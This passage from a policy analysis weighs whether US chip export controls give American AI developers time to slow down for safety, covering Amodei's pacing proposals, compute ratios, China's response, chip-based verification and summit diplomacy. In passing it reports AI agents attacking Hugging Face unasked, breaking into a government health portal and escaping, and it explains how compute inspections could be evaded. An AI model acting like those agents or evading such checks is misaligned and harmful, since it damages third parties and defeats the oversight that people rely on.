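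### How to test the link

None of this evidence ties a change in safety spending to a chip shock, and no study seems to have measured the link directly. The November 2026 rule on remote access offers a chance to do so, because it should hurt Chinese startups that rent chips abroad more than companies with many chips at home. Researchers could record each company's safety effort before and after February 17, 2027, when the grace period for existing data centers ends, and calculate

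effect = (change at companies that rent abroad) − (change at companies with their own chips)

Changes that affect both groups equally, such as a new Chinese law, would cancel out. Few companies publish their safety budgets, so researchers would need substitutes: the number of safety tests published with each model, the number of days between the end of training and release, and the results of one fixed jailbreak test run on every new model. With perhaps half a dozen companies to compare, researchers could detect only a large effect.

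Researchers could make a similar comparison among American developers, because the rise in hourly compute rents in early 2026 hurt those without long contracts most. The comparison would have to end in June, because the incidents that began in July pushed OpenAI and Anthropic to spend more on safety regardless of what they paid for chips.

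## Do export controls give developers room to slow down, or do they intensify the race?

Supporters of export controls often argue that the controls make AI safer as well as keeping the United States ahead. If Chinese developers are far behind, American ones can test their models for longer without fear that China will overtake them. The argument needs all four of these premises:

- Compute is the real American lead over China.
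- Export controls preserve that lead.
- American developers will use it to slow down and make their models safer.
- Chinese developers won't cut corners in response to falling behind.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the best-known version of this case. Some of his critics think controls, or talk of a race, make AI more dangerous. Others think any slowdown helps China.

### Amodei's proposals

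In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei calls on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One reason is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors. The other is that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same flaws could take over the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

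He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could now greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

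In a passage quoted in Shultz's *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026), Amodei also says American companies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, because those projects would otherwise pull ahead. He therefore wants the United States to sell China neither AI chips nor the machines that make them, to stop unauthorised distillation and to improve security at AI companies. On this view, the controls determine how much time developers have for safety.

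In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a law that combines risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still wants to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable. According to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026), he said in December that he would support a pause only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China.

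### Is compute the real lead?

Parrack puts the American advantage in AI compute at about 9 to 1 and considers it more important than the lead in models. The lead in models is only a few months, and a rival could erase it by stealing a model's weights or copying its methods, but could not copy a million chips that way. Wang's estimate of 7 to 1 may be consistent with Parrack's, because Chinese companies rent about a quarter of their compute abroad, and excluding those chips would raise the ratio to more than 9 to 1.

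Parrack argues that with this much compute, the United States could slow down and still keep up. A leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart could match that lab's research with about 29 percent of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

He adds that even if Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. He calculates that if China used half its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for everything else as China. That figure, (9 − 0.5) / 0.5 with China's total compute as 1, assumes that only one American lab matches China's research compute. If five labs each did, the ratio would be 13.

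A bigger weakness is that the 9-to-1 ratio compares countries, while individual companies do the research. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute and the United States might not. Chinese developers have roughly 3.5 to 4 million H100-equivalents in total, and OpenAI, the largest American user, had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A Chinese state project that took control of half that Chinese compute would have had about as much as OpenAI did then. It would have had to take chips from paying customers and link data centers owned by different companies, including data centers abroad. Pooling would be slow and expensive, and OpenAI has grown since, but a pooled project could still remove most of any single American lab's advantage.

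In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what a lead in AI means. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, better cyber defenses or AI in more of its factories. He argues that Amodei asserts, but doesn't show, that a Chinese lead in models would let China dominate democracies militarily. His objection applies less to a lead in compute, because more chips can run more AI for any of these purposes, though building drones takes more than chips. The objection mostly undermines Amodei's limit on the slowdown. If a short Chinese lead would do little harm, American companies could slow down by more than the length of their own lead.

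### Do the controls preserve it?

The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, points out that compute is one of the few inputs to AI development that supply-chain controls can restrict. China has plenty of data, factories and engineers, which American rules can do little about. Chinese executives confirm that chips are scarce. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Wang Qi, then a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, who said in 2025 that tighter controls would widen the gap with the United States in the short term. DeepSeek's founder has said that the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power for the same results.

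The main objection to export controls is that they push China to make its own chips sooner, although Beijing wanted a chip industry long before 2022. Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028* cites an unnamed executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's push for self-sufficiency. But an executive who wants to buy American chips has a reason to play down that effect.

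For safety, the timing matters most. Rhodium forecasts a 5- to 17-fold compute gap in 2030 under strict controls, so on those figures the American lead should last at least until then. If the controls do speed up Chinese chipmaking, the lead will eventually shrink, which would give American developers more reason to use it soon.

### How much time would the lead buy?

Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, less than the extra year or two Amodei wants. Anthropic's paper estimates that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed the loopholes in the chip controls and stopped distillation.

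The time available also depends on how Chinese developers keep up, since they seem to gain almost as much from copying and published methods as from their own research. American labs do research about 1.9 times as fast as Chinese labs, so a seven-month lead equals about 13 months of Chinese research (7 × 1.9). The table shows how long that lead would last if American labs slowed to the Chinese labs' speed.

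| What Chinese developers gain from American work | Time until they catch up | Extra time for safety |
|---|---|---|
| As much as now | 15 months | 7 months |
| About half as much, in line with the slower American research | 28 months | 13 months |
| Nothing | They don't catch up | Nearly 6 months every year |

The extra time is how much longer American labs take to reach the same point at the slower speed than at full speed. A complete stop would also buy between 7 and 13 months. The truth probably lies between the first two rows. Chinese developers could keep learning from old papers and existing models for a while, but they would have fewer new American models to distill.

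On these assumptions, stopping copying could give developers as much time as a much longer lead would. Parrack argues that pacing would also give American labs time to protect their secrets from foreign spies, which they are not on track to do. Chip controls may also help limit copying. Anthropic argues that distillation needs a minimum amount of compute, so a developer with fewer chips would get less out of it.

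Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, calls a US slowdown "painful self-sabotage". He points out that people downloaded Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, three billion times in six months. In his view, Amodei's rules would stop American companies from competing with it, because nobody can recall an open model after its release. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one company's software may download the same model many times. But Leavy is right that such rules would restrict American open models but not Chinese ones, unless China adopted them too.

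According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers such worries by saying that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

### Have American developers used the lead to slow down?

Anthropic's May paper doesn't propose a slowdown. In its hopeful scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, while American labs keep releasing models that are large advances. The lead gives democracies time to set the rules for AI, but if developers used that time to slow down, the lead would probably stop growing.

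By September the leading companies at least said they wanted to slow down. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's proposal the day he published it. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea two days earlier.

The companies' actions since then have been more modest. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, and Parekh reports that it already applies a 14-day version of its proposed speed limit on AI building AI. If that means a two-week delay for each new generation of models, each delay uses up about 7 percent of a seven-month lead. OpenAI paused some of its training twice and cancelled a release because of escapes and disappointing test results. There is no sign that its lead over China influenced those decisions.

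Anthropic signed contracts that will nearly double its quarterly bill for compute. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that it also didn't delay its plans to sell shares to the public. More spending on compute can be compatible with pacing, which Parrack defines as running research below its maximum speed, for example by capping its compute, while companies continue to serve customers. To check whether a company was pacing, outsiders would need to know what share of its chips it used for research, which companies rarely publish.

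A lead over China also gives a company little room to slow down if its closest rivals are American. If Anthropic slowed down alone, its customers could move to OpenAI or Google, however far behind the Chinese labs were. Export controls can't solve this problem. Amodei's second step is meant to, but he says some of the most useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and a joint limit on new models could look like such an agreement.

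Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will make other companies compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". He thinks this works best if Anthropic leads, but admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is still racing, which encourages others to race, and that even the best current safety standards are far too low.

The US government has sent mixed signals. Leavy reports, and agrees with, Trump's declaration in September that whoever wins AI wins. According to Parekh, the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June and then restricted OpenAI's. These restrictions delayed the use of the models but didn't necessarily slow research. The White House has since published an Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

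Developers have not yet used the lead to slow down much. The strongest evidence of restraint is OpenAI's pauses, which accidents explain better than export controls do.

### How would China respond?

Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies in the United States and China to release models sooner with less testing, and would make governments reluctant to regulate. It reports that in 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs published any safety test results, and none published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. An independent assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in April 2026 found that the model failed to refuse requests of this kind far more often than the leading American models.

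The Chinese labs were already behind and short of chips, and this didn't make them careful. But the evidence doesn't show that the controls made them less careful, because nobody has compared their safety work before and after October 2022.

Shultz objects that Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China don't care about losing control of AI. Anthropic's own paper says a growing number of Chinese researchers do care. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Xi said at the September summit in Washington that people must keep control of AI as it develops, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears about it.

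Race models suggest that a hostile rival is most tempted to take risks when it is slightly behind, and least tempted when it has no hope of catching up. A seven-month lag looks like the dangerous case. A two-year lag might be safer, or the rival might think it could close the gap by taking a bigger gamble.

Bauschard worries about a different response. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, *Foreign Policy* magazine's research arm, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Controls meant to allow more time could then cause a shock that cut off most of American developers' new chips. This is speculative, but the potential loss is so large that even a small increase in its likelihood would be a strong reason not to maximize the American lead.

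### Anthropic's interest, and who sets the pace

Anthropic stands to gain commercially from the controls. They weaken Chinese developers that offer cheaper models, and while chips are scarce, they leave more of them for American buyers. Shultz argues that distillation is also a commercial problem rather than the security threat Amodei describes. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but notes that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, and expects him to revise them if they hinder the company.

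Amodei replies that Chinese models hardly compete with Anthropic's. He said at Davos in January that Anthropic had almost never lost a business contract to one, according to TBPN Digest (2026), a site that summarises a technology talk show. In November he wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. His claim about contracts is plausible for large companies, but it is weak evidence about customers who choose mainly on price, and he made it before Kimi K3 came close to the leading American systems. As for the sacrifices, Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

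Supporting stronger chip controls has a downside for Anthropic. In March 2025 its support had already put it at odds with Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Semafor, and it still uses Nvidia's chips. Stronger controls could also be the right policy even if Anthropic profits from them, but its interest is a good reason to look for evidence elsewhere. Parrack's analysis helps somewhat, though he assumes that pacing improves safety and asks only whether the United States is in a position to do it.

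Karpf mainly objects that the industry shouldn't regulate itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earned a fifth of that, many would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if they earned the same, the money would come from people invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to the energy company Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

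In his November essay, Amodei calls for federal legislation that sets minimum rules, lets states exceed them, and keeps companies liable for harm even if they follow the rules. That would deal with Karpf's point about enforcement, but evaluators' pay would remain a problem unless the law also funded them independently.

### How chips could help to verify an agreement

If the United States and China agreed to slow down, each would want to know whether the other was complying. Chips make this easier to check because inspectors can count them, unlike ideas, and a large training run needs tens of thousands of them, along with a lot of power, for weeks or months.

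Satellites are the simplest check, but they are imprecise. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus, for example, ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. That is precise enough to discover a huge secret data center, but not to show whether its owner was respecting a limit of 100,000.

A second method checks where a chip is. The chip holds a secret key that proves its identity, and it answers a message from a server in a known place. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time it takes to reply limits how far away it can be:

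distance ≤ speed of light × reply time / 2

The Chip Security Act, one of three chip-control bills that Amodei supports according to Mowshowitz, would require sellers to be able to check the location of advanced chips. Sellers could do this by measuring how quickly a chip replies to a server. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing would need at least 30 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. If a chip sold to a Singapore data center never replies faster than that, someone has probably moved it. But a location check can't show who is using a chip, so it doesn't prevent remote access.

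In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how chips are being used. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint, a short code computed from the model in its memory that reveals nothing about the model. The owner would keep records of every large training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and repeat small parts of the recorded training to see whether the fingerprints matched.

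Inspectors would need to check relatively few chips. If a country had a million chips and used 10,000 of them for a forbidden training run, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 10,000 (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the country used 100,000, a sample of 30 would give about the same chance.

Sampling works only if inspectors have a complete list of chips. For chips made at TSMC, an outside body could build the list from TSMC's records. But only the Chinese government and Chinese companies know how many chips SMIC makes for Huawei. If 10,000 of those never appeared on the list, sampling would not find them. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories, which Beijing has much less reason to grant if China doesn't depend on other countries for chips.

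A rule on large training runs would also miss more of the work as AI does more of the research. Thousands of AI agents running experiments don't need one huge cluster, and from outside they look much like agents working for customers. To detect them, inspectors would have to examine what the agents were working on, which companies and governments would resist much more strongly than a count of chips.

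Trust in the hardware is also a problem. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied there were any. Building reporting into American chips would give Chinese buyers another reason to choose Huawei's.

### Trading chips for safety commitments

Washington could also offer China chips in return for limits on AI. It already attaches conditions to the chips it lets China buy, such as testing in the United States and checks on remote users, but these concern trade and security. A licence could add requirements that a Chinese developer publish safety tests or admit outside evaluators.

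In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) believe that Beijing will never accept a deal that leaves China permanently in second place. They therefore argue that the United States should be prepared to threaten trade measures that would throttle China's AI development, in order to get an agreement that binds both sides.

This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's wish to coordinate with China while keeping the controls in place. If Washington withholds chips whatever China does, Beijing gains nothing by agreeing to limits. Washington also carried out one of its main threats when it restricted remote access in November, so it can no longer bargain with that threat, though it could still offer to relax the rule.

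Rented chips are in some ways the best ones to bargain with, because the owner of a foreign data center can see roughly how much computing a customer does and can cut the customer off. A chip sold to China cannot be shut off remotely unless it needs a new digital licence every few weeks to keep working, as some researchers have proposed. The November rule may therefore push Chinese developers towards chips that nobody outside China can monitor. However, the rule allows for licences, so Washington could grant access to developers that accept inspection.

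The United States would have less to bargain with if China had its own supply of chips. If Chinese developers lost access to all rented compute today, they would lose about a quarter of their total, and their research would slow by about 13 percent if speed follows the square root of compute. If Chinese factories produced enough chips to reduce the rented share to a tenth, the same cutoff would slow research by only about 5 percent. Huang's argument for selling to China is stronger on this point than on others, since customers who depend on American chips have more to lose. But the United States can't create that dependence alone. When it reopened sales of the H20 in 2025, Beijing told companies not to buy it.

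Any chips that Washington offered China in a deal would also shrink the US lead that is supposed to give developers time for safety work. The trade would make sense if China's commitments slowed its AI development enough to offset the extra chips, and if inspectors could confirm the slowdown.

### The hotline and the Shenzhen summit

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25, and the two governments agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents and start a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Their statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one replaces "AI" with "super intelligence". Before the summit, officials had discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree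 to open AI incident reporting channel*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

The hotline could be useful if an accident crossed borders, as when OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health portal. But the announcement doesn't define an incident. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about suspicious activity by its agents, so officials will have to decide which events to report. The hotline doesn't limit what either country builds or let either one inspect the other. At most, it may make later agreements easier by getting officials used to sharing bad news.

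Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the remote-access rule took effect. Xi had greeted Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In friendly opening remarks, Trump talked about farm exports, trade and Iran, and Xi talked about managing differences.

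The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it, so any such agreement is probably still vague.

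The Shenzhen summit produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the dispute over new American chip restrictions continued, and Washington kept the restrictions. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from three summits in a year.

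The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce lasts until January 10, 2027. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that Beijing needs to negotiate with friendly officials in Washington before Miami to stop further export controls. So far the two governments have bargained over chip restrictions together with minerals and tariffs, but kept their talks on AI safety separate.
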